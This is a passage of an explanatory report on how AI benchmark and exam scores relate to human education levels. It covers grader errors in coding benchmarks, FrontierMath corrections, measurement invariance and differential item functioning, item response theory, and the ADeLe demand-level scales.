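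0.76p + 0.085(1 − p)

A model that solves 80% of the tasks would score 62.5%, and one that solves 10% would score about 15%. Such a grader makes strong models look weaker, weak models look stronger, and the difference between them smaller.

The two figures may not mean this. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports wrong verdicts in about a third of the runs, which is possible only if 24% and 8.5% are shares of all the runs. In that case, the tests understated the models' average success by 15.5 points. Either way, the judge was a language model, and Datacurve gains when people lose confidence in SWE-bench Pro.

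OpenAI had reasons both to find faults in the benchmarks and to overlook them. The audits attributed many of its models' failures to faults in the tests, and both benchmarks had been awkward for the company. METR notes that Anthropic's models led SWE-bench Verified for most of its history, and The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 scored only 31 points on SWE-bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on other coding tests. But OpenAI had helped to create SWE-bench Verified and had recommended SWE-bench Pro, so it was also admitting its own mistakes. The examples it named are better evidence than its motives, because the tasks are public and other programmers can check them.

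### FrontierMath

Private benchmarks are harder for outsiders to check. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps nearly all of its FrontierMath problems secret to avoid contamination. Mathematicians reviewed each problem before release, and from second reviews of a random sample Epoch AI estimated that about 1 in 20 needed correction. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a new review, with help from AI, had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records that, after people had checked the results, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

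The corrections and removals affected 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part, so someone who could solve every sound problem might have scored as little as 62% on the original version. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the new version raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same. Rebuilding ImageNet had also changed models' scores but not their order.

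Epoch had little to gain from announcing that its own benchmark was so faulty, but OpenAI, like every developer, benefits from higher scores. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned the 300 core problems, owns them, and can see the solutions to all but 50. Epoch can publish results for any model, but it needs OpenAI's permission to show the problems to anyone else, so outsiders can't easily check the corrections.

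### Correcting for guesses

A sound multiple-choice test still gives credit for luck. Suppose that a candidate knows the answers to a share s of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. With k options per question, her expected score is

p = s + (1 − s)/k

and solving this for s gives the standard correction for guessing:

s = (p − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k)

With four options, correcting for guessing turns a score of 70% into (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 60%, and a score of 34% into (0.34 − 0.25)/0.75 = 12%. On this estimate, the weaker candidate knows the answers to a fifth as many questions as the stronger one, although its raw score is about half as high. The correction doesn't change the ranking of candidates who answer every question.

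The correction for guessing assumes that candidates guess blindly, which is often false. A candidate who knows 40% of the answers and can rule out two of the four options on every other question will score 70%, because she gets half of her guesses right. The correction credits her with 60%. A model that picks up clues from how the options are worded would benefit in the same way. Misconceptions have the opposite effect, and a candidate who repeatedly chooses a tempting wrong option can get a corrected score below zero. When much depends on the result, it is better to remove the options and ask for the answer itself, although somebody then has to grade it.

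### A routine for checking a score

A tester can estimate the grading errors without reviewing the whole test by having experts check a random sample of the answers the grader rejected and another of those it accepted. The experts should decide whether each question is sound and each answer correct without seeing the official answer, the grader's verdict or who gave the answer. They should look at the official answer or an AI-written review only after making their own judgment, as OpenAI's engineers did with the analysis from its automated filter. At least two experts should read each case, and the tester should report how often they disagreed.

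In an invented example, a model scores 70% on 1,000 questions, all of them sound. The experts read 100 rejected answers and find that 20 are correct. They also read 100 accepted answers and find that 5 are wrong. The corrected score is

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 72.5%

Reading only the rejected answers would have given a score of 76%, because it would have missed the wrong answers that were accepted. With samples of this size, the audit adds a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. The tester should therefore publish the original 70%, the corrected 72.5% with its margin, and both error rates (20% of rejected answers and 5% of accepted ones).

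If some questions are broken, the tester should repair or remove them for both the model and the people, and say how many she removed. She should also check the grading of the people's answers as well as the model's, because the two may be written differently and a grader may misread one more often than the other.

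## Reading an exam result as an education level

A score can pass all of these checks and still be weak evidence of an education level. If a model matches the average final-year student on a chemistry exam, calling it "high-school level in chemistry" extends the result to everything such students can do in the subject. Teachers and universities make the same inference about students every year and are usually right, but they rely on facts about students that may not be true of models.

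### Why exams work for people

A student who sits a chemistry exam has normally taken a course first. The exam may have 40 questions on a course of 150 hours, so it samples only a small part of what she studied. She doesn't know in advance which part, so she has to prepare for all of it. During the course she also had to do things the exam leaves out, such as measuring acids and writing up failed experiments.

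A person's abilities tend to be related, so a good exam result is some evidence of abilities that the exam didn't test. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, cite a correlation of 0.48 between people's general cognitive ability and their knowledge of a job. The correlation between cognitive ability and performance on work samples, which are tasks taken from a job and judged by its standards, is 0.38.

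Finally, researchers can follow candidates after the exam and compare their exam results with their university grades or supervisors' ratings. If the results predict these poorly, the exam's designers can change it.

A model has part of the first support. It has probably trained on more chemistry text than any student reads, so a new exam may be a fair sample of its knowledge, but it hasn't taken a laboratory course. The second support is mostly missing, because scores that correlate across models don't establish a model's level relative to people. The third is the hardest to supply. Developers replace their models every few months, so by the time anyone has followed one model's work for a year, few customers still use it. A link between one model's exam results and its work might also hold for its successor, but someone would have to test that.

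### When equal scores mean equal ability

The condition that would let a tester read a model's score like a student's is measurement invariance, which requires equal scores to mean equal ability in both groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, take the formal definition from a 1993 paper by Meredith. Let X be the result on a test and θ the ability that the test should measure. Invariance holds if

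P(X = x | θ, person) = P(X = x | θ, model)

for every score x and every ability θ. In other words, a person and a model with the same ability must have the same chance of getting any given score.

Long multiplication shows how this can fail. A child's chance of multiplying 348 by 27 correctly rises with her skill in arithmetic, while a calculator always gets it right. Riemer and Peter compare reading human abilities into a model's exam score to concluding that a calculator "understands" mathematics because it is faster than any person. Sühr and colleagues use a simple equation for an item that shows what goes wrong:

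X = α + λθ + ε

Here α is a constant, ε is noise, and λ is how strongly the result depends on the ability θ. Researchers estimate α and λ separately for each group and compare them. For long multiplication, λ is well above zero among children but zero among calculators, so a calculator's right answer is no evidence about θ.

Nobody can observe θ directly, so testers look for signs that invariance has failed. One sign is differential item functioning (DIF). To check an item for DIF, testers compare members of two groups who did equally well on the test overall. If one group still does better on that item, the item shows DIF. Exam designers use this method to find unfair questions, such as a mathematics problem in difficult English that second-language students get wrong more often than classmates who are equally good at mathematics.

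In a hypothetical example, a student and a model each answer two of four chemistry questions correctly. The student gets the two that require reading a diagram and balancing an equation, and the model gets the other two. One pair of results could be luck, so the tester collects answers from many students and many runs of the model that also scored two.

| Item | Students with a total of 2 | Model runs with a total of 2 |
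|---|---|---|
| Read a diagram of particles | 85% | 25% |
| Balance an equation | 60% | 60% |
| Choose the right formula | 35% | 40% |
| Apply a memorised rule | 20% | 75% |
| Average total | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The diagram item shows strong differential item functioning (DIF) against the model, and the last item shows strong DIF in its favour. A teacher who knows only that a student got two items right can expect her to read a similar diagram correctly about 85% of the time. The same expectation for the model would be far too high. On a test with three diagram items and one rule item, students who got two right on the original test would average 2.75 correct answers, and the model would average 1.5.

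Ying and colleagues call a system human-level if its accuracy equals or exceeds people's, and human-like if its errors and uncertainty also resemble theirs. The model in the example is human-level on the four items but not human-like. That supports a claim about those items, but a broader claim based on what is known about students requires showing that the model resembles them in the relevant way.

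### Six chatbots and a school chemistry test

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) applied this check to real exams. They had answers from 931 high-school students to a chemistry test of 22 multiple-choice items, and from more than 4,800 people to the 40 quantitative items of a university entrance exam. Six chatbots, an older and a newer model from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each took both tests 20 times. The newer models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

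For each item, the researchers modelled the probability p of a right answer:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG

R is the candidate's score on all the other items, and G is 0 for a person and 1 for a chatbot. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, people and chatbots with the same R have the same chance of answering the item correctly. If β₂ is not zero, one group has an advantage, and β₃ lets that advantage change with ability. The researchers flagged an item only if the difference was statistically significant and large enough to improve the model's fit by at least a set amount.

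They flagged ten of the 22 chemistry items and ten of the 40 entrance items. To see how many flags chance would produce, they replaced the chatbots with random groups of people 50 times. The method then flagged nothing on the entrance exam. It repeatedly flagged three weak chemistry items, one of which was among the original ten, so nine of the chemistry flags look solid. (A simpler method that the researchers also tried gave many false alarms.)

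On average, the chatbots got about 76% of the chemistry items right and the students about 71%. Five of the flagged items show how little we can conclude from that small gap.

| What the item requires | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that table salt consists of ions | 56% | 87% |
| Tracking concentration as a solution changes | 43% | 92% |
| Applying conservation of matter to a whole experiment | 48% | 98% |
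| Interpreting particles or labels in a solution | 92% | 48% |
| Seeing what "measured under the same conditions" implies about gases | 78% | 37% |

Two chemistry experts reviewed the flagged items and concluded that the chatbots did well where students fall for common misconceptions, and badly where a question depended on a diagram, subtle wording or a long calculation. This explanation is plausible, but the experts knew which group each item favoured before they explained it. They also didn't compare the flagged items with unflagged ones, some of which may have had diagrams too.

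The chatbots received each test as a single PDF and had to return a list of final answers, which may have made the diagrams unnecessarily hard for them. Twenty runs of one chatbot share the same training and many of the same mistakes, so they are less independent than twenty students. With only six chatbots, the significance tests probably overstate how certain the results are. The published item scores also pool older and newer chatbots, whose overall results formed two separate groups, so the scores don't show whether the newer ones still misread the diagrams.

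Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis can also miss an advantage that affects the whole test, because it compares candidates with the same score on the rest of the test. If a model has seen every question in training, all its scores rise together, so it is matched with higher-scoring candidates and no item stands out. If a model answers every item correctly, there is no pattern of errors to examine. Flagged items are therefore evidence against invariance, but finding none doesn't establish it.

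Other studies have found that the items that are hard for people aren't reliably hard for models. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared models' confidence in the right answer with how often people got it right. The highest correlations, on intermediate-level reading questions, ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across models. On some other items, the models were more confident when people found the item harder. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes a study of 1,031 items from a Brazilian national exam, in which ten models consistently made the items look easier than they are for people. An examiner can assume that a student who solves the hardest problems would manage most of the easy ones, but that assumption is much weaker for a model.

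Even among models, the same question can measure different things in different languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found differential item functioning (DIF) relative to English in an average of 48.3% of items in MGSM, a set of translated school mathematics problems, and 31.8% in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. For MMLU in Swahili, the figure was 69%. The study didn't include people, but it suggests that a level measured in English shouldn't be assumed to hold in Swahili without a separate test.

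Researchers have found invariance failures in personality tests too. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes models that tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores didn't match the models' behaviour in later tasks and sometimes indicated the opposite. Tests of ability may transfer better to models than these tests of attitudes, since a model can't solve an equation just by agreeing with it.

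Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests designed for AI. Such tests would help researchers understand how models differ from each other. They can't replace human tests for a claim that a model has reached a human education level, because that claim compares the model with people. The comparison requires questions that measure the same thing in both.

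### Grade equivalents and mental age

Schools had trouble turning test scores into education levels long before AI. Some American tests report a grade equivalent, written as a school grade and a month. If a fourth-grader, about nine years old, gets a grade equivalent of 7.0 on a fourth-grade mathematics test, she has scored as well as a typical student starting seventh grade would on the same test. She is very good at fourth-grade mathematics, but she hasn't shown that she can do seventh-grade mathematics, because the test didn't include any. The publisher may even have estimated the seventh-graders' score from the trend in lower grades, without giving them the test.

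The label "PhD-level" usually has the same fault. Experts with doctorates average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, so a model that scores 70% matches them on difficult multiple-choice questions. The score doesn't show that the model can do doctoral research, because the benchmark doesn't include any. A model that scores 96% has done better than those experts on the same questions, but that doesn't put it at a level above the doctorate. Likewise, top marks in a final school exam show that a model can answer that exam's questions, and only a test of university work could show that it has reached a higher level.

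PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science, has a similar conversion. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the test. According to the OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA*, 20 points are roughly equal to a year of learning, though the OECD warns that changes in scores are always complex to interpret. By this conversion, a model that scored 100 points above the average student would be five years ahead. That wouldn't show that the model had reached the level of a 20-year-old at university, because PISA doesn't test what students learn there.

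The average student's score also changes over time. In OECD countries, reading scores fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, or about 1.4 years of learning by the same conversion. A model whose score stayed at the 2015 average would have matched a typical 15-year-old in 2015 and been more than a year ahead of one in 2025, without improving.

Test designers can try to put several grades on one scale by giving neighbouring grades some questions in common. They link fourth grade to fifth, fifth to sixth, and so on. Each link has an error, and the errors accumulate. If each is typically off by 0.2 of a grade and the errors are independent, the eight links from fourth to twelfth grade are together off by

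√8 × 0.2 ≈ 0.57

of a grade. The content changes along the way too, from arithmetic to algebra and perhaps calculus, so a position on the scale may mean something different at each end. Extending the chain to a doctorate would be harder still. A school exam and a thesis have no questions in common, and a question that separates one school student from another is usually too easy to separate one chemist from another.

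In 1926 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone criticised a related measure, mental age, which describes a person's test performance by the age it corresponds to. He pointed out that the term could mean the age at which a given score is average, or the average age of the people who get that score. These can be quite different. Suppose that the children in a study have an average age of 10 with a standard deviation of 2 years, that their scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and that age and score correlate at 0.8. A score of 62 is average for 13-year-olds:

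50 + 0.8 × (10/2) × (13 − 10) = 62

But the average age of the children who score 62 is

10 + 0.8 × (2/10) × (62 − 50) = 11.9

so the same child has a mental age of 13 by one definition and about 12 by the other.

Education levels have the same ambiguity. Suppose that 2% of adults have a doctorate, and that they average one standard deviation above everyone else on a vocabulary test, with the same spread. A model that matches their average has a "PhD-level vocabulary" by the first definition. But only about 3% of the people with that score have a doctorate, because so many more people don't have one. By the second definition, the model's vocabulary is at the level of a group in which most people have no doctorate.

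Thurstone also objected that mental age makes little sense for adults. Average scores stop rising with age, so a very high score isn't the average at any age. Education levels have a similar limit, because a doctorate is the highest degree that most universities award. Calling a model "beyond PhD level" because it outscores every group of people tested doesn't identify a higher level of education.

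### What a degree certifies

Exams are only part of what a student needs to earn a diploma or degree. A high-school diploma usually requires several years of classes and coursework. Future doctors and teachers also have to treat patients or teach classes under supervision. The most important requirement for a doctorate is original research.

| Part of a science doctorate | How the university checks it | Does a question-and-answer benchmark cover it? |
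|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the field | Courses or a qualifying exam, in many programmes | In part |
| Supervised practice | A supervisor follows several years of work, including failed experiments | No |
| An original contribution | Examiners read a thesis and usually question its author | No |

A strong benchmark score is evidence for the first row, and it could be enough if "PhD-level" means only that a model knows as much as people with doctorates. But a company that hires someone with a doctorate is usually also paying for what the other two rows describe. It wants someone who has chosen a method, seen it fail and found another.

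People with the same education also vary widely in ability. The OECD estimates that 29% of 15-year-olds in its member countries, including those whom PISA doesn't reach, are low performers in reading, mathematics and science. In science, these students struggle to interpret simple data or find evidence in a graph. Many will finish school, so "high-school level" could describe a system that struggles to read a graph or one that would win a mathematics contest.

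Examiners also set a minimum standard for doctorates, and many candidates far exceed it. Anyone who claims that a model has reached doctoral level should specify whether its work matches the weakest passing thesis or a typical one.

### How well tests predict job performance

Even for people, the link between tests and work is weaker than many readers may expect. Sackett and colleagues re-examined earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of others) of how well hiring methods predict job performance, which most of the original studies measured by supervisors' ratings. A correlation of 0 means a method predicts nothing, and 1 means it ranks people perfectly. The last column, which is calculated assuming bell curves, gives the chance that a person one standard deviation above average on the measure will be an above-average worker.

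| Measure | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Chance of above-average work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 68% |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 67% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 64% |
| Test of cognitive ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 63% |
| Years of education | 0.10 | Not re-estimated | 54% |

The revised figures are lower because of a change in a statistical correction. Employers have ratings only for the people they hired, whose test scores may vary less than those of all applicants, and this can make a test look less useful than it is. Earlier researchers raised their estimates to allow for this. Sackett and colleagues argue that they usually raised them too much, because most studies tested existing employees hired on other grounds.

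They kept the correction for unreliable ratings. Two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, which lowers the correlation with any test. For job knowledge, the observed correlation was 0.31 and the assumed reliability of the ratings was 0.60, so the corrected figure is

0.31 / √0.60 ≈ 0.40

The knowledge has to be relevant to the job. The 0.31 comes from 59 studies of tests written for the job in question. When the average also included tests on other subjects, it fell to 0.22. The 0.10 for years of education doesn't prove that schooling is useless, because people in the same job often have similar schooling, which leaves little variation to study.

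Results also vary between workplaces. For tests of job knowledge, the true correlation may be below 0.23 in about one setting in ten. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, a follow-up by the same team, recommends that employers consider this spread as well as the average. The estimate for cognitive ability may still be too high for modern work. *A contemporary look at the relationship between general cognitive ability and job performance* pools 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and finds a correlation of 0.22.

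A correlation of 0.40 between exam scores and job performance accounts for only 16% of the differences in performance between workers. Exams predict work imperfectly, but that alone is no reason to dismiss a model's exam score, because the same argument would rule out exams for people. However, the 0.40 describes differences among people, so it can't be applied to a model.

Tests of job knowledge predict people's job performance slightly better than work samples do, which is somewhat surprising. The order could well be reversed for models. A person who knows a trade's rules has usually spent time practising it and shown some persistence, so her knowledge is a sign of other useful qualities. A model can acquire the same knowledge from text alone. This is only a reason to expect a difference, and testing it would require scores for many models on both kinds of test and on actual work.

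### The OECD's comparisons of AI with people

The OECD's *Putting AI to the test* compared two versions of GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT, with 15-year-olds on PISA tasks in reading, mathematics and science. Both versions outperformed the average student in reading. This is a clear norm-referenced result, and the comparison was easy to make because the students had already taken the test. But it doesn't show that either version reads as well as a 15-year-old in general, for example when following a long novel or noticing sarcasm in a friend's message.

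The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published as a trial version in June 2025, rate a system from 1 to 5 on each of nine scales instead of giving it a school level. Six scales cover mental and social abilities, such as language, creativity and problem solving, and the other three cover vision, manipulation (handling objects) and the intelligence of robots. Each level describes what a system can do "accurately and consistently", and the scales lead up to full human equivalence. The work took five years and involved more than 50 outside experts.

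The OECD rated the AI systems of the time between levels 2 and 3 across the scales. These ratings are compatible with the claims of PhD-level performance from the same summer because the two use different standards. A benchmark score is an average, so a model can make up for failures on easy questions with successes on hard ones. The OECD's indicators require consistency, so repeated failures on simple tasks should keep a system at a lower level.

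Nine separate ratings describe a model's uneven abilities better than a single school grade does. But they depend on experts' judgements of the available evidence, and with only five levels, a model could improve a lot without changing level. Level 3 in language and level 3 in manipulation also don't represent equal amounts of ability. The original ratings predate GPT-5 and later models, so they are a poor guide to current models. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* makes keeping the indicators up to date a priority for 2026.

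A further paper, OECD (2026), uses the indicators to compare AI's capabilities with what occupations require. It finds that some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems, and others to robotics and machine vision. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative support is the closest match with current AI. This comparison is more useful to an employer than a school level, but a match between two sets of ratings doesn't show that an AI system has done the job.

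### The case for using exams anyway

Exams still have advantages that are hard to find elsewhere. Every candidate gets the same questions and marking rules. Thousands of people have already taken them, so a tester may not need to recruit anyone for a human baseline. Exam boards often have people's answers to each item, which few AI benchmarks provide, so testers can check for DIF, as Zeinfeld and colleagues did. Most readers have also sat exams, so they have some idea of what a pass involves.

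Failing an exam can be more informative than passing it. A model at high-school level in chemistry should be able to pass a high-school chemistry exam, so failing one under fair conditions shows that the model is not at that level. Passing is weaker evidence because it is only one of the things a model at that level should be able to do. The chatbots scored 37% on the question about gases, which 78% of the students answered correctly. This is a good reason to doubt that the chatbots were at the students' level on that kind of problem, though a tester would first want to check whether they did any better when given the question on its own instead of in a long PDF.

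Some purposes require only the exam score, not an education level. Zeinfeld and colleagues wanted to know which questions a student could answer by cheating with a chatbot, and for that it doesn't matter whether the chatbot understands chemistry. A publisher checking a new answer key, or a school deciding whether to let students take a test at home, also needs only a result such as "It gets 76% on this test, and students average 71%."

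## Placing models and people on one scale

Getting 57% of very hard questions right can take more ability than getting 76% on a school test, but the percentages alone don't show this. Researchers have therefore tried to place tasks on a common scale of difficulty, so that they can describe a model by how hard a task it can do. They have measured difficulty in three ways: from the pattern of right and wrong answers, from a description of what the task requires, and from the time people need to do it. Only some of these methods also place people on the scale.

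### Item response theory

Exam boards use item response theory (IRT) to compare candidates who took different versions of a test. In its simplest form, every candidate has an ability θ, every item has a difficulty b, and the probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

In the Rasch model, a candidate whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. One unit more ability raises this to 73%, and two units to 88%. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) gives the model's formula and mentions a more flexible version in which some items separate strong candidates from weak ones more sharply than others.

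A statistical program estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of who answered which items correctly. Counting failures alone can miss differences in difficulty. If half of a group of weak models fail one item and half of a group of strong models fail another, the failure rates are equal but the second item is harder. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) uses item response theory (IRT) because an item's difficulty should depend on how capable the models that fail it are.

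If researchers fit the scale only to models, they can't use its numbers to compare models with people. The formula depends only on the difference θ − b, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero point, often the average of the models in their data. An ability of 1.5 then means "well above the average of these models", and the same model could drop to 0.5 when researchers add stronger models. *BRIDGE*, a 2026 paper on predicting how long tasks take people, notes that the data determine an IRT scale only up to a shift and a stretch, so the scale's numbers have no meaning of their own.

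Having people answer the same items as models places both on one scale only if the items are equally hard for both. In an invented example, researchers fit a scale to models, and item A has a difficulty of 0 and item B a difficulty of 1. People then get 73% on item A, which puts the average person at about 1.0, and 90% on item B, which puts the same person at about 3.2. These estimates conflict because measurement invariance has failed. The average person's apparent level therefore depends on which items the tester includes, and a tester who used only item A would not see the conflict.

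There are also few models to test. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that item difficulties calibrated on tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large human samples. IRT is still useful for ranking models that took different tests, as long as readers don't take the ranking as evidence that a model has reached a human level.

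### Rating what each item demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) judge an item's difficulty from its content. Their method, ADeLe, rates each item on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two are "atypicality", which is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in books or online, and "volume", which reflects how long a competent person needs to read and complete it.

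A task's rating on a scale is its demand level, from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high). For example, predicting that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, although someone moved it while she was away, may be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. For the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study.

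GPT-4o, a language model, rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, using a written description of each level with three example items per level. This produced 289,944 ratings. To check them, five people rated a sample of 50 items for each scale and settled their larger disagreements in a meeting. Agreement between their consensus and GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. But all five people co-wrote the study, so outsiders might interpret the descriptions differently.

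Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on the items. They read off a model's ability on each scale in three steps:

1. Keep only the items on which no other demand has a higher level, so that the demand in question is the most likely cause of failure.
2. Calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve.
3. Find the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the first step left 3,785 items for knowledge of natural sciences, and the curve crossed 50% at level 4.3. The model should therefore answer somewhat more than half of the undergraduate-level questions correctly and fewer than half of the graduate-level ones. Repeating the steps for every scale gives an ability profile of 18 numbers.

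An ability of this kind is more stable than an average score. The model got 62% of the 3,785 items right. Zhou and colleagues calculate that copying each level-5 item 500 times would bring the average below 40%, because the test would consist almost entirely of hard questions. The success rate at each level would not change, so the ability would still be 4.3. Adding new models to the study wouldn't change the ability either, but it could shift every number on an IRT scale.

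The profiles also differ in ways that are lost in an average. Larger models had higher knowledge levels. Models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, did better on logic and quantities, identifying relevant information, and understanding other minds. The result for understanding other minds is tentative because only about 300 items tested it.

The ability estimates for the strongest models depend more on an assumption. The battery has few good items at level 5 or above, so the researchers fixed the upper end of each curve by adding an artificial point with no successes at level 20. This point carries half the weight in the fit, so a model that still succeeds on most level-5 items gets an ability above 5 that comes partly from the added point. o1 already got 84% of the battery right, and today's models are considerably stronger. They would probably need the second set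 of descriptions that Zhou and colleagues propose, which covers levels 5 to 10+.

### Predicting success on new tasks

A profile is more useful if it predicts which new items a model will get right. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and an item demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the item requires level 4 of the second ability and the model has only level 2. Comparing averages would have suggested success, because the model's average ability is well above the item's average demand.

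They trained a small prediction program for each model on the 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They scored each program by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen item that the model got right than to one that the model got wrong. A program that used only the model's average score would get 0.5, the same as guessing. The table compares the demand levels with two alternatives: a language model trained further on the text of the questions, and a program that used numerical summaries of the questions' words.

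| Items to predict | Demand levels | Trained language model | Word summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand levels predict no better than the trained language model on familiar tasks, but they do better on items from new sources, which is the harder and more useful case. The averages don't show that the demand levels do worse with reasoning models. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o but 0.71 for o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard items, which is plausible, and the problem will get worse with newer models unless someone adds harder ones.

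The study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. It used text questions whose answers a program can check. The researchers excluded tasks that require long written answers or have several valid answers, so the results don't show that a profile predicts success in a job full of such tasks.

No people took the battery either. The researchers instead based the levels on a rule of thumb that about 1 person in 10 to the power of (level − 1) can answer an item at a given level, so level 3 means 1 in 100 and level 5 means 1 in 10,000. They used education statistics for the knowledge scales and then extended the rule to all the others. Scores of 4.3 on two different scales are therefore comparable in human terms only if the rule holds for both.

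### Calibrating the levels to the world's population

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to replace the rule of thumb with estimates from human data. If p is the share of the world's population that would answer an item correctly, the item's level is

L = −log_B(p)

which means that 1 person in B^L succeeds. The base B sets how fast success becomes rare as the level rises. With a base of 10, level 3 is 1 person in 1,000. (The original rule of thumb put it at 1 in 100, so the two versions don't even start from the same place.)

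The researchers collected items with known human success rates from five sources, including PISA, TIMSS (an international test of school mathematics and science) and ICAR (a free set of reasoning tests). They rated the items with ADeLe's scales, then had language models estimate what share of the world's population would succeed on each. In one PISA item, students had to calculate a man's walking speed using a formula that links the length of his steps to their number per minute, and 19% of those tested got it right. The language models had to convert such figures into a share of everyone alive, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and other factors.

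Finally, the researchers fitted a line for each scale:

difficulty = β₀ + m × demand level

and took B = 10^m. The bases turned out to be very different from each other. For knowledge, B is about 5.1, so level 3 means 1 person in 5.1³, or 133. For attention, B is about 17, and level 3 means 1 in 4,900. If this is right, a model at level 3 on both scales is much more unusual by human standards in attention than in knowledge.

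However, the formula uses only the slope of the line and drops the intercept β₀. The paper defines the difficulty on the left as 0.5 − log₁₀(p), so the complete line gives

p = 10^(0.5 − β₀ − mL)

For knowledge, β₀ is 0.80 and m is 0.71. At level 3, the exponent is −2.43, which corresponds to about 1 person in 270. The same calculation also changes the other scales.

| Scale | Base B | People who succeed at level 3, from B³ | With the intercept |
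|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 4,900 | 1 in 2,300 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 133 | 1 in 270 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 15 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 56 |

The gap between attention and knowledge shrinks from about 37-fold to 9-fold. For spatial reasoning, the choice determines whether a level-3 item counts as solvable by half of humanity or by fewer than 2%. The "1 in 133" figure is therefore best treated as a rough illustration of the method.

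Some passages also leave it unclear whether the bases describe difficulty for people or for AI models. The equations and the caption of the main figure use the estimated success of the world's population. But in explaining the results, Romero and colleagues refer to AI models instead. They write that a higher base means "model error rates" grow faster, and they describe extra length as a steep barrier "for a transformer model", the type of AI system behind today's chatbots. The equations suggest that the bases are meant to describe difficulty for people, but the paper would need a correction to settle the question.

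### Estimating people with language models

To check the method, Romero and colleagues gave language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as younger participants or one country, and had them estimate the rate for the whole sample, which the researchers already knew. The estimates from five models were off on average by 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR and by 12 to 16 points on TIMSS.

A tester who made no adjustment, and assumed that the whole sample would do as well as the subgroup, would have been off by about 7 points on ICAR and 13 on TIMSS. The language models were more accurate than this on ICAR. On TIMSS, two of the five were slightly more accurate and the other three were less accurate. All five models' estimates also tracked the true order of the items less well than the unadjusted figures did, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.71 compared with 0.83.

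The failures on TIMSS also had a geographical pattern. In one group of countries, which included the United States, England and Australia, the correlation was about 0.59. In another, which included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, it was about 0.02, so the estimates there were useless for telling hard items from easy ones. Romero and colleagues attribute this to cultural distance and conclude that the calibration must account for it. It is still a serious problem for a scale meant to represent the whole world, because most people live outside the first group.

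Estimating success rates for the world's population is also a much bigger step than estimating them for a sample from part of it, and nobody has the true worldwide figures to check against. On the ICAR items, one language model's estimates of worldwide success differed from the test takers' actual results by 17 points on average, and another's by 34. Some difference is expected because the test takers were mostly students, but its estimated size evidently depends on which model is used.

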